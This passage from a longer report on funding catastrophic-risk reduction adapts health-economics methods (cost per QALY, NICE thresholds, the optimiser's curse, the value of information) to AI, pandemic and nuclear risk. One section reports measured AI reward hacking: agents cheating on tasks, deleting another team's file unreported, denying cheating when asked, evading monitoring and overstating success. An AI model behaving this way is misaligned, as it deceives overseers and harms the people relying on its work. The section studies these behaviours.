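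Uncertainty about whether a programme lowers or raises risk quickly shrinks its expected benefit. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 60% chance that a programme lowers the annual risk of nuclear war by one basis point, and a 40% chance that it raises the risk by the same amount. The expected reduction is only a fifth of a basis point. If the chances are even, it is zero, however much the funder spends. Doctors faced the same uncertainty about the heart drugs encainide and flecainide until a trial with 89 deaths settled it, but there is no such trial for nuclear strategy.

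Resilient foods could also do harm if leaders who knew their people could eat after a nuclear war became more willing to risk one. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else covers the losses. Denkenberger and colleagues estimated this effect from the 1980s, when scientists first predicted nuclear winter. The expected death toll of a nuclear war rose about tenfold, and arsenals fell by about 20% before the Cold War ended, which might have reduced the damage from a war by 10%. They inferred that moral hazard would cancel about 1% of the benefit of resilient foods, and used averages of 4% in the survey version and 0.4% in Sandberg's. The estimate rests on one episode, and the fall in arsenals had several possible causes, including the Soviet Union's bankruptcy. Still, if the foods prevent 20% of the harm from a war, knowing about them would have to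 raise the chance of war by more than a quarter for the programme to do more harm than good.

### AI safety: cheating rates as a surrogate

AI researchers have plenty of measurements, including a recent one of how often AI systems cheat. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes a test of reward hacking, which means satisfying the scoring of a task without doing the task properly. The score is the share of runs in which an AI agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was using and didn't report it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

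Gray Swan files the test under "loss of control", one of its four catastrophic risks. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the reason, which is that small-scale cheating is a warning of worse behaviour when more is at stake. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives some support for this. It describes the attack on Hugging Face as reward hacking, because the OpenAI agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, and mentions an Anthropic study from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

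These findings link cheating to computer crime and to other bad behaviour in experiments. No one has linked it to a catastrophe, so the value of a lower cheating rate is very uncertain. Gemini 4 Neon's rate is ten times GPT-6.2 Astra's. If the chance of catastrophe fell in proportion to cheating, a cut of that size would lower it from the superforecasters' estimate of 2.13% to about 0.2%. But the same cut might do nothing if the danger comes from systems that behave well in tests and badly elsewhere.

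Cheating is also hard to measure. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, points out that human inspectors and AI judges can both miss it, and avoids the problem by planting loopholes whose use a program can detect. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked, according to Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Results from ordinary use are a useful check on such tests. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, looked at 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of agents evading monitoring and of agents overstating their success, each in about 2% of sessions.

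The heart drug trial points to a further risk. A developer who trains a model to score well on a cheating test may teach it to avoid that kind of cheating, or to recognise tests, without making it safer. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, which reduces the risk but cannot rule it out. Researchers could test part of the link between scores and harm by checking whether models with low scores cause fewer incidents in real use. That would be a first step towards what cardiologists did for blood pressure, though such incidents are very different from a catastrophe.

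### Safety research that speeds up AI

Money for AI safety could also raise the risk, by making AI systems more capable or more profitable. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Safety researchers helped develop it to make AI systems do what people want. But it made chatbots pleasant enough to sell, and ChatGPT's success brought a surge of investment. People who worried about the dangers of AI also helped found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which now compete to build the most powerful systems.

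How much harm this does depends on how much the lost time would have reduced the risk. If an extra year of preparation before dangerous systems arrive would cut the risk by 10%, a safety programme that cuts the risk by 1% would do net harm if it brought those systems forward by more than about five weeks. If a year of preparation would cut the risk by less, the programme could bring them forward by more and still be worthwhile.

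Defenders of safety research reply that companies had strong commercial reasons to develop the same techniques, so safety researchers may have sped up their development by only a few months or not at all. They also argue that a field with no experience of real systems would have little to offer when dangerous ones arrived. Critics can answer that a few months is more than the five weeks in the example. The objection seems weaker for some kinds of work. Tests that detect cheating probably add less to a company's sales than methods that make a model more helpful, although companies can also use these tests to improve their products.

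## Budgets, thresholds and diminishing returns

Even with trustworthy estimates of what every programme achieves, a funder still has to turn them into a budget, and "cost-effective" can then mean several things. The funder may want to know whether one programme is worth its price, how much to spend in total against a risk, or how to divide a budget that someone else has set. Most published work on catastrophes deals with the first two questions, but readers often use its answers for the third, where they don't apply.

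### What a threshold measures

In principle, the threshold equals the opportunity cost, which Claxton, Martin and colleagues (2015) set out to measure for the NHS in *Methods for the Estimation of the … Cost-Effectiveness Threshold*. That cost depends on how much health the NHS produces with its last pound, not on how much people value their health.

Claxton and his co-authors compared the 152 local bodies, with different budgets, that once bought nearly all of England's health care. They estimated how a 1% change in an area's total budget changed its spending on each of 23 groups of diseases, and then how a 1% change in spending on a group changed deaths from those diseases. Areas with sicker people get more money, so a simple comparison could make spending look harmful. They therefore used census variables that predict spending and that, they argued, affect deaths only through spending.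 According to *Health Opportunity Costs*, they could identify an effect on deaths in only 11 of the 23 groups. In most of the others, such as mental health, care mainly improves the quality of life, so they had to extrapolate.

The result was £12,936 per QALY for 2007–08. The hypothetical drug described earlier costs an extra £18,000 and yields 0.6 QALY. At that rate, the £18,000 would have produced 1.39 QALYs in the services that lose it, so if the drug were approved, other patients would lose more than twice as much health as its recipients would gain.

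Zamora and Towse (2023), in *The cost-per-QALY threshold in England*, dispute Claxton and colleagues' figure. An earlier version of Claxton and colleagues' work gave £18,317. The estimate fell because the spending changes for separate diseases did not add up to the change in the total budget, and the team distributed the missing money proportionally. They also had to make assumptions about how much longer people live when a death is prevented, and about how to convert deaths into QALYs. They reported an 89% chance that the true threshold is below £20,000, but Zamora and Towse point out that this reflects only the statistical uncertainty in the effect on deaths. Under other assumptions that Zamora and Towse find plausible, the central estimate is between £20,000 and £30,000. Towse's employer, the Office of Health Economics, was founded by the drug industry's trade association, though this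 does not by itself invalidate the criticism.

*Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative* (Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues, 2026) argues that estimates from different methods and data have converged at around £13,000 per QALY, well below NICE's range. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because largely the same researchers produced the estimates and used the same assumptions to convert deaths into QALYs. Still, none of these estimates reaches £20,000, and the case for raising the threshold did not rest on a higher one.

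Cross, Claxton and Hill (2026), in *Health costs of the UK-US trade deal on pharmaceuticals*, calculate that the deal behind NICE's new range will cost the English NHS an extra £44.7 billion by the end of 2036. If no new money covers this, they expect the displaced care to result in about 229,000 excess deaths. Claxton is also an author of the threshold estimate, so that estimate and this one are not independent evidence.

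A payer could also set a threshold by asking what people would pay for better health. *Country-Level Cost-Effectiveness Thresholds* traces many official thresholds to this idea, including the WHO's old rule of one to three times national income per person. Willingness to pay can help a government decide how much to spend on health in total, but it is misleading within a fixed budget, because people may be willing to pay £30,000 for a QALY while a nearby hospital is producing one for £13,000.

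Nobody has an opportunity-cost threshold for preventing catastrophes. Claxton and colleagues could compare 152 places with different budgets and death rates, but there is only one world in which to observe whether a nuclear war happens. Analysts therefore fall back on willingness to pay. That is reasonable if the money comes from taxpayers who would otherwise have spent it on themselves, but much too lenient if it comes out of a health or aid budget.

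### A $400 billion package

Shulman and Thornley apply the willingness-to-pay test to a package of measures that the United States could fund for ten years. They itemise its costs as follows.

| Measure | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Biosecurity plans in the 2023 federal budget request, continued for a second five years | $176.4 billion |
| A national observatory that tests waterways and sewage for new pathogens | $122.4 billion |
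| A larger budget for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
| Measures against nuclear war | up to $10 billion |
| AI safety and governance | up to $10 billion |
| Total | $319.6 billion |

They round this up to "less than $400 billion". To estimate the benefit, they start from Ord's estimates and put the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people at about 1.85% over the decade. They then assume that the package lowers this chance by at least 0.1 percentage points. To defend that figure, they imagine a great many worlds like ours, which vary in ways that match our uncertainty about our own. They claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of these worlds, which they call a low bar.

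The rest is arithmetic. A cut of 0.1 points saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the lowest value of a statistical life that the US Department of Transportation used in 2021, this comes to $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then suppose that the whole cost falls at the start and the whole benefit after ten years, and discount at 7% a year, the harshest official rate:

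$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ = $646 billion

The package passes because its benefits exceed its costs by $246 billion. About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive, so it would pass even without counting future generations. Shulman and Thornley's best guess is that it would cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points. With that figure, a middle value for a life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are over 20 times the costs.

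In QALYs the result is closer. At $100,000 per QALY, a common rule of thumb in America, they calculate a benefit of $412 billion, barely more than the cost. The package costs about $97,000 per QALY, which NICE would refuse, but about $19,400 with the 0.5-point cut, which NICE would accept. Whether a health system would approve the package therefore depends on the assumed effect, for which the only evidence is the thought experiment.

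The test also doesn't show how to divide money between the risks. About 94% of the itemised cost is for biosecurity, but the 0.1 points apply to the package as a whole. The total would be the same if the $10 billion for AI produced the whole effect and the $300 billion for biosecurity produced none, or the reverse. Health analysts avoid this problem by adding interventions one at a time and estimating what each adds, as the WHO's programme does.

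Testing each part of the package separately would not help much, because the test is so easy to pass. On Shulman and Thornley's most cautious assumptions, cutting risk by one basis point is worth $64.6 billion. The $10 billion for AI would therefore pass if it cut risk by about 0.15 basis points over the decade, and so would the $10 billion for nuclear risk. A funder with only $10 billion would find that both are worth funding, but not which to choose.

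Shulman and Thornley assess pandemics separately from the other risks in one part of their case. COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion by one estimate. Cutting the annual chance of such a pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, and the biosecurity measures cost about $30 billion. If such a pandemic happens once a century, that cut means preventing a fifth of them, which Shulman and Thornley think is easily achievable. The margin is thin, but the argument doesn't depend on forecasting an unprecedented event.

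### How much to spend in total

The economist Charles Jones begins *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) with COVID-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of national income, through reduced economic activity, in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that high. Jones accepts that 4% may not have been the right amount, so he builds a model to estimate how much should be spent to reduce the risk from AI.

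A person has income y and divides it between consumption, c, and spending on AI safety, x. At the end of a period, ten years in the main version, AI kills everybody with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. People who survive enjoy the rest of their lives, which have value V, discounted by a factor β because they come later. The person chooses x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV, where c + x = y

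Here u(c) is the satisfaction from consumption. One more dollar on safety costs u′(c), the satisfaction that dollar would have bought. It gains −δ′(x) × βV, the fall in the probability of death multiplied by the value of staying alive. At the best level of spending the two are equal:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

Now multiply both sides by x and divide by u′(c) × c. If s is the share of income that goes to safety, the left side becomes x/c, which is the same as s/(1 − s):

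s/(1 − s) = η × δ(x) × [βV ÷ (u′(c) × c)]

The term η is the elasticity of the risk, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The term in square brackets is the value of a person's remaining life divided by their annual consumption. Jones takes 0.01 for η, 1% for the risk and 180 for the bracketed term (a life valued at $10 million divided by consumption of $56,000). Their product is 1.8% of national income.

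For a fuller answer, he assumes that some of the risk can never be removed and that the rest decays exponentially as spending grows. In the baseline, the risk is 1%, money can remove at most half of it, and spending an entire year's national income would reduce it to 0.75%. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of income every year for ten years. It is 8.3% if the starting risk is only 0.5%, 5.9% if only a fifth of the risk is removable, and 29.5% if people also care about one future generation the size of the present one.

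Jones also derives when the right amount is zero. This happens when the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety, which is approximately when

ξ × T × WTP < 1

where ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's income would eliminate, T is the number of years, and WTP is what people would pay to be rid of all the removable risk, as a share of a year's income. In the baseline this is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If the starting risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, it would be 0.3, and people should spend nothing.

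Since nobody knows the inputs, Jones ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random. The starting risk, for example, ranged from 0 to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of income. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of runs and zero in 33.1%. When he let the risk range up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of runs with zero spending fell to 12.8%. The chapter published in *The Economics of Transformative AI* (2025) keeps the conclusion that spending at least 1% is justified in most scenarios. Gilson's (2026) interview with Jones gives the same results, an average of about 8% and zero spending in about one run in three, and equates 1% of income with more than $310 billion a year.

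However, the baseline is inconsistent with the value of life it assumes. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years costs 1.58 years' income and lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones values a remaining life ten years from now at about 120 years' consumption, so the 0.33-point reduction is worth 0.0033 × 120, or about 0.4 years' income. People would pay about four times what the reduction is worth to them.

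The mismatch appears to come from units. The spending curve measures income in units of a decade's income, so one year's income counts as a tenth, but the model values life in years of consumption. Measuring both in decades turns the 120 into 12. The left side of the test for zero spending then drops from 3 to 0.3, and the best spending in the baseline is zero. The simulations use the same equation, so their spending levels should fall too, although some spending would still be optimal in runs with a large and easily removable risk.

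Jones's simpler formula holds up better after the correction, giving 0.18% of income, or about $56 billion a year, instead of 1.8%. It assumes that a 1% rise in spending always has the same proportional effect, which makes the first dollars extremely productive. They are not on the full model's exponential curve. The case for large spending therefore depends mostly on how much the early money achieves, which had the least evidence in the last section. *The Economics of p(doom)* also concludes that the world spends far too little on AI safety, but it bases this on what a planner would pay to escape the risk, so it adds no evidence about what the early money achieves.

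### The charity objection

Impatient_Longtermist (2025), in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, or factors of ten), put worldwide spending on AI safety in 2024 at just over $100 million and concluded from Jones's paper that the United States alone should spend thousands of times as much. A commenter replied that Jones values a life at $10 million, while charities recommended by GiveWell, the American charity evaluator, save a life for about $5,000, so the same money could save some 2,000 times as many lives, and with much more certainty.

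Impatient_Longtermist answered that Jones was making a case to American policymakers, in the units they already use and counting only American lives, rather than ranking good causes. This defence of Jones is right, since the US government does not compare road barriers with malaria nets either. But the defence does not help a foundation that can spend anywhere in the world, whose opportunity cost is the $5,000.

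Such a foundation needs to know how many lives a billion dollars of AI safety spending saves worldwide, and published assumptions about this differ very widely. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* mentions a proposed fund that would aim to cut existential risk by 0.01% for $100 million to $1 billion. The table compares that target with the other estimates. The conversions are recalculations that count only people now alive, apply no discounting, and assume that an existential catastrophe would kill all 8 billion.

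| Source of the estimate | Basis points removed per $1 billion | Cost per expected death averted |
|---|---|---|
| Jones's baseline, first dollars | 0.001 | $1.1 million |
| Shulman and Thornley's package, assumed minimum | 0.025 | $80,000 |
| Shulman and Thornley's package, best guess | 0.125 | $16,000 |
| The proposed 0.01% fund | 1 to 10 | $125 to $1,250 |
| Denkenberger and colleagues, AI safety researchers | 18 | about $70 |

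The charities, at about $5,000, are in the middle of the table. A foundation should buy malaria nets if it accepts the top rows, but not if it accepts the bottom rows. Some of the gap is real disagreement and some comes from scale, since Jones is considering hundreds of billions of dollars a year and the fund's target applies to the first billion or less.

### Splitting a fixed sum

If the catastrophes are equally deadly, a funder can divide a fixed budget among them without putting a value on a life. If the last million dollars spent on pandemics removes more risk than the last million spent on AI, the funder should move money from AI to pandemics until the last million spent on each removes the same amount of risk. A risk should get nothing if the first dollar spent on it would remove less risk than the last dollar spent elsewhere. Economists call this equalising marginal returns.

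An example shows how it works. **All the numbers in it are invented**, and they are there to show the behaviour of the rule. A funder has $10 billion for AI, pandemics and nuclear war, and each catastrophe would kill the same number of people. Each risk has a part that money can remove, R, and spending x billion dollars leaves

R × e^(−kx)

of it, where k is the rate at which the money works. The next billion then removes about R × k × e^(−kx), which starts at R × k and falls as spending grows.

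| Risk | Removable risk (R) | Rate per $1 billion (k) | Basis points removed per $1 billion at the start | Best spending | Basis points removed in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1% | 0.05 | 5 | $3.7 billion | 17 |
| Pandemic | 0.5% | 0.2 | 10 | $4.4 billion | 29 |
| Nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.1 | 5 | $1.9 billion | 9 |

The funder can find the best split by spending each dollar where the return is highest. Pandemics start with twice the return of AI and nuclear war, so they get the first $3.5 billion. By then their return has fallen to 5 basis points per billion, the same as for the other two. The funder then divides the remaining $6.5 billion so that all three returns stay equal as they fall. AI's return falls most slowly as spending rises, so AI gets $4 of every $7, with $2 going to nuclear war and $1 to pandemics.

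AI is the largest risk but does not get the largest share here. With a budget of $20 billion, AI would get the most, at $9.4 billion, followed by pandemics at $5.8 billion and nuclear war at $4.7 billion. With $3 billion, it would get nothing. Which of the three is the best cause therefore depends on the size of the budget.

The last dollars of the $10 billion budget remove risk at 4.15 basis points per billion, or $241 million per basis point. This is the funder's threshold, in the same sense as Claxton and colleagues' £12,936. The funder should take up a programme against a fourth, equally deadly risk only if it costs less than $241 million per basis point, because the work it would displace removes risk at that cost. Doubling the budget raises the threshold to $321 million, so a threshold borrowed from a richer funder would be too high.

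The split is very sensitive to k, the number that funders know least about. The table changes only the rate for AI.

| Rate for AI per $1 billion | AI | Pandemics | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 (half) | nothing | $5.6 billion | $4.4 billion |
| 0.05 | $3.7 billion | $4.4 billion | $1.9 billion |
| 0.1 (double) | $6.7 billion | $3.3 billion | nothing |

At half the rate, AI gets nothing, because its first billion removes 2.5 basis points, while the other two programmes still remove 3.2 per billion after absorbing the entire budget. At double the rate, arms control gets nothing, because its first billion removes 5 basis points, while AI and pandemic spending both still remove 5.1 per billion when the money runs out. A factor of two is small compared with the differences in the earlier table, which are as large as a factor of 16,000. Changing the number of deaths has a similar effect.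 If a nuclear war killed half as many people as the other catastrophes, arms control would get nothing even at the original rates.

The total risk reduction is much less sensitive than the split. With the original rates, the best allocation removes 54.8 basis points, and giving each risk a third of the money removes 53.9. Spending everything on pandemics removes 43.2, and spending everything on AI removes 39.3. Near the best allocation, moving a dollar from one risk to another adds almost as much risk as it removes.

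All this depends on the budget being large enough for returns to diminish noticeably. If every rate were a hundred times lower, the curves would be almost straight over $10 billion, and the whole budget should go to pandemics. A gift of $10,000 also changes each risk too little to alter the ranking, so a small donor should give everything to the best programme.

### Neglectedness

Funders often prefer neglected problems, meaning those that few others fund, because of diminishing returns. The first researchers in a field take the most promising projects, and later ones get what is left.

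Health systems offer some evidence of diminishing returns. *Estimating health system opportunity costs* finds that the same percentage increase in spending prevents fewer deaths in English areas that already use their money efficiently. A likely reason is that these areas have fewer deaths left to prevent, and the remaining ones are harder to prevent. An Australian study it cites found that public health spending achieved more in places with worse health.

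How much neglect matters depends on how quickly returns diminish. Suppose two risks are identical except that one already receives $100 million and the other $10 billion, roughly the figures for AI safety and pandemic preparedness. With logarithmic returns, as in the comparison of resilient foods with AI safety, the next dollar does 100 times as much for the neglected risk. With the exponential curve, it does about 7 times as much at a rate of 0.2 and 1.6 times as much at a rate of 0.05. All of these curves are plausible, and there are no outcome data for catastrophes to show which is right.

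The return on extra spending sometimes rises before it falls. The observatory in Shulman and Thornley's package would cost $18.4 billion to set up and $10.4 billion a year to run, so the $4.4 billion for pandemics in the invented example would not cover the set-up. A pilot in a few cities is possible, but it might detect a new virus too late to matter. When programmes need a minimum size, moving money a little at a time can leave a funder with several half-built projects, so the funder should compare whole programmes instead. A field can also be neglected because people have looked at it and found nothing useful to fund.

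Nuclear war is among the least neglected risks in the world if spending on deterrence counts as prevention, and among the most neglected if it does not.

### When money is not the scarce input

The rule of equal marginal returns applies to any limited resource, which in AI may be computing power. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that gives 50% of its computing power to making its models more capable, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. At full speed, the developer takes 18 months to build AI better than the top human experts, and Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. A regulator who wants more safety research can take the computing power from customers or from capability research.

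Gan compares the two sources of computing power by how much risk each removes for a given loss to customers. Taking it from capability research also gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives, but customers wait longer for the finished system and for the computing power that finishing it would free. In Gan's baseline, taking it from customers removes more risk for the same loss if they would end up with more than 63.5% of the computing power once the research is over. As the regulator takes more, each further unit taken from customers hurts them more than the last, so the balance shifts towards slowing the research. Returns diminish as they do in the $10 billion example, but here the reason is a growing loss to customers.

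If customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have had in those 18 months, and the developer does most of the extra safety work early, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. Gan says these probabilities are assumptions, and nobody has measured how quickly safety research reduces risk. The model is still useful to a funder because its largest gains come from a rule about how a company uses its own computers. OpenAI made a similar commitment in 2023, pledging a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligent AI over the next four years.

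Some measures against nuclear war would also cost little money but are difficult in other ways. Shulman and Thornley's list includes Ord's proposal to take American land-based missiles off their highest state of alert. That would cost very little compared with running the arsenal, but a funder with $10 billion could not buy it, because the decision belongs to a president, who would have to be persuaded that it is safe.

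## Uncertainty that can be given probabilities

The best split of the $10 billion in the invented example depends on how quickly money reduces AI risk, which the funder does not know. Health economists also work with uncertain inputs. They assign probabilities to the possible values of each one, then calculate how likely they are to make the wrong choice and how much it would be worth to learn more. This requires probabilities that the decision-makers accept. If they cannot agree on any, they need other methods.

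### Probabilistic sensitivity analysis

The standard method, probabilistic sensitivity analysis, is a Monte Carlo simulation like the one Denkenberger and colleagues used for resilient foods. Each run of the model gives the costs and QALYs of a treatment, and the analyst counts how often the treatment is worth its price.

The invented drug described earlier costs an extra £18,000 and yields 0.6 QALY. Suppose the trials leave three equally likely gains of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 QALY. At £25,000 per QALY, the drug has to yield at least 0.72 QALY to be worthwhile, and the chance of that is one in three. At £35,000 it needs only 0.51 QALY, and the chance rises to two in three. A cost-effectiveness acceptability curve plots the chance that a treatment is cost-effective against the threshold. NICE asks for this chance at both ends of its threshold range, and for the chance that the treatment is not cost-effective.

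A low chance of being cost-effective is not in itself a reason to refuse a treatment. If a drug at the same price yielded 0.3 QALY in two thirds of the runs and 1.8 QALYs in the rest, it would be worthwhile only a third of the time at £25,000. But its average gain would be 0.8 QALY, so a payer who wanted the most health for its money should buy it. Programmes against catastrophes similarly tend to offer a small chance of an enormous benefit. NICE's committees also seem to follow the average. *Will the reformed Cancer Drugs Fund address the most common types of uncertainty?* (Morrell and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 29 cancer appraisals and found that the expected cost per QALY, not the amount of uncertainty, drove the decisions.

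The simulation's results are only as reliable as the distributions used for its inputs. NICE's manual tells analysts not to choose these arbitrarily. For a drug's effect, the distribution normally comes from the trials, and a larger trial gives a narrower one. Where data are lacking, NICE accepts distributions that analysts obtain from experts by a formal method. Analysts also have to allow for inputs that rise and fall together, and to test models with different structures, since a simulation cannot show that the model's structure is wrong.

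For catastrophes, almost every probability distribution is a judgement. Suppose the funder in the $10 billion example thinks AI rates of 0.025, 0.05 and 0.1 are equally likely. AI gets nothing at the lowest rate and something at the other two, so it will get money in two thirds of a simulation's runs. That share comes entirely from the funder's assumption. If the funder had put 60% on the lowest rate, the share would have been 40%. The same thing happens in larger models, where it is harder to see. Jones's average for the best level of spending on AI safety more than doubled when he widened the range for the starting risk, and no data could show which range was right.

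### Averaging before dividing

The order of the calculation also matters. NICE asks analysts to calculate expected costs and expected QALYs first, and then the ratio. For the invented drug, the expected gain is 0.6 QALY and the ratio is £30,000. An analyst who instead calculated a ratio for each possible gain would get £60,000, £30,000 and £20,000, which average about £36,700. That is above the top of NICE's range, although the drug and the evidence are the same.

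The error can be much larger with catastrophes because the possible effects vary so widely. Suppose a $1 billion programme is equally likely to remove 0.1, 1 or 10 basis points of risk. It removes 3.7 on average, at a cost of $270 million per basis point. Averaging the three ratios instead gives $3.7 billion, nearly 14 times as much. If the programme might have no effect, one of the ratios is infinite. If it might do harm, as critics say of missile defence, one of the ratios is negative, which lowers the average and makes the programme look cheaper.

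### The optimiser's curse

Even a funder who has done all this correctly should expect the chosen programme to do worse than estimated. The programme with the highest estimate is likely to be one whose estimate was too high, since that error helped it to rank first. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and showed that it appears even when each estimate is unbiased.

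If three options are all worth exactly zero and the estimates have a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1, the highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. This overestimate shrinks when the options differ in value. If their true values are one standard deviation apart, the option with the highest estimate is overestimated by 0.54 on average and is the best option 73% of the time. At three standard deviations apart, the figures are 0.07 and 98%. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 for options one standard deviation apart because of a simulation error, which *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixed. The overestimate grows with the number of options, and is about two standard deviations for 30 options of equal value, according to Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

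A funder who backs the programme with the higher estimate will tend to overestimate its benefit, and more so when the estimate is noisier. Suppose a pandemic programme and an AI programme would each remove exactly 10 basis points per billion dollars, but their estimates have standard deviations of 1 and 5 basis points respectively. The funder will choose each programme half the time. On average, the estimate will be too high by about 0.16 basis points when the funder chooses the pandemic programme and by about 3.9 when the funder chooses the AI programme.

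When a calculation puts AI safety or arms control far ahead of pandemic preparedness, part of the lead is probably error. The leading programme may still be the best one, since a large true advantage also produces a high estimate. Funders cannot avoid this problem by refusing to calculate. The blog Coverage Critic (2019) points out that someone who compares charities informally is also picking a winner from uncertain and possibly biased impressions.

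### Correcting the winner

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, proposed a remedy in its *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). One of his examples is BeerAdvocate, a website where drinkers rate beers out of 5. The site gave every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score of 3.66. A beer with ten real reviews of 5 therefore scored 4.33, and one with a hundred scored 4.88, because a high rating is lowered less when there is more evidence for it.

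Karnofsky applied the same idea to charities. Before looking at a programme's estimate, the funder writes down a prior, which is a distribution for how good such programmes generally are. If the prior and the errors both follow bell curves,

adjusted estimate = P + (E − P) × p² ÷ (p² + e²)

where P is the average of the prior, p is its standard deviation, E is the estimate and e is the standard deviation of its error. A precise estimate has a small e and hardly moves, while a rough one falls most of the way back to P.

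The table applies the formula to two programmes. The rough estimate of 18 basis points per billion dollars was derived earlier from Denkenberger and colleagues' assumptions about AI safety researchers. The other numbers, including the prior average of 2, are invented.

| Programme | Estimate | Standard deviation of the error | Adjusted estimate if p = 3 | Adjusted estimate if p = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
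| Well measured | 6 | 1 | 5.6 | 6.0 |
| Rough | 18 | 12 | 2.9 | 10.0 |

With the same two estimates, the well-measured programme comes out ahead by a factor of two under the narrower prior, but the roughly measured one comes out comfortably ahead under the wider prior.

David Barry, a reader of Karnofsky's post, found the same sensitivity in a real disagreement between two charity evaluators. He took a published estimate of roughly $100 per life saved and assumed it described a charity in the top 5%. An average charity would then save a life for about $260 if the middle 95% of charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10, and for about $4,500 if they differ by a factor of 10,000.

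Karnofsky accepts that people can rarely justify a prior formally, because they can disagree about which group of programmes to compare with. He would rather state an intuition openly than hide it in a formula. His argument is most controversial for very large claims. If the prior is a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and someone claims a benefit of X with a standard error of X, the adjusted value is X/(X² + 1). A claim of 1 is then adjusted to 0.5, but a claim of 1,000 is adjusted to only 0.001. Toby Ord replied in the comments that the bell curve is the wrong shape for such cases. A prior with fatter tails gives more probability to extraordinary programmes, so it reduces extraordinary estimates by less. The WHO's estimates of the cost per healthy year of life vary widely within a single region, which gives some support for fat tails.

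Some organisations can get a prior from data. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) does this for companies that run online experiments, using the results of past experiments to correct the results of new ones. No funder has a set of measured results for programmes that prevent catastrophes. Coverage Critic therefore objects that the Bayesian remedy replaces a messy question with a tidy one that is no easier to answer.

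That objection is fair if the aim is a single corrected number. But the funder can also work out how wide the prior must be to change the decision, a threshold NICE calls a switching value. In the table it is about 6.8 basis points. A funder who is confident that such programmes differ by less than that should back the well-measured one, and doesn't need an exact prior.

### The value of perfect information

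A funder can sometimes pay for research to reduce its ignorance instead of correcting for it. The value of perfect information is the average result if the decision-maker could learn the truth before choosing, minus the average result of the best choice without that knowledge. This is the most that research could be worth.

At a threshold of £25,000 per QALY, the invented drug's three possible health gains give a net loss of 0.42 QALY, a net loss of 0.12 QALY or a net gain of 0.18 QALY per patient. The average is a loss, so the payer refuses the drug, for a net gain of zero. If the payer knew the true gain, it would approve the drug only in the third case, for an average net gain of 0.06 QALY per patient. Over 5,000 patients that is 300 QALYs, or £7.5 million, so another trial should cost no more than that.

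The same calculation applies to the $10 billion. If the three rates for AI are equally likely and the funder has to choose now, the best split is $4.22 billion for AI, $4.24 billion for pandemics and $1.54 billion for nuclear war. The table compares this split with the best split for each rate.

| True rate for AI per $1 billion | Basis points removed if the funder knows the rate | Basis points removed by the split chosen without knowing |
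|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 51.49 | 45.73 |
| 0.05 | 54.80 | 54.75 |
| 0.1 | 72.99 | 70.15 |
| Average | 59.76 | 56.88 |

Knowing the rate is worth a risk reduction of 2.88 basis points, or about 0.03 percentage points. An extra $680 million would buy the same reduction. The funder could also spend up to about $680 million of the original $10 billion on finding out the rate and be no worse off.

Most of the value of perfect information comes from the lowest rate, where the funder would otherwise waste $4.22 billion on AI. A study that showed only whether the lowest rate was the true one would be worth about 2.4 basis points, more than four fifths of the total. If the possible rates were much further apart, at 0.005, 0.05 and 0.5, perfect information would be worth about 4.6 basis points. The increase is limited because at the highest rate a few billion dollars already removes most of the AI risk,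 so choosing the split without knowing the rate loses little.

Information has no value if it would not change the split, or if it arrives after the money has gone.

### Managed access and the Cancer Drugs Fund

Under managed access, a health system's payer funds a drug for a limited time while the company and the health service collect the missing evidence. The payer then decides again whether to fund the drug. England's largest managed access scheme is the Cancer Drugs Fund.

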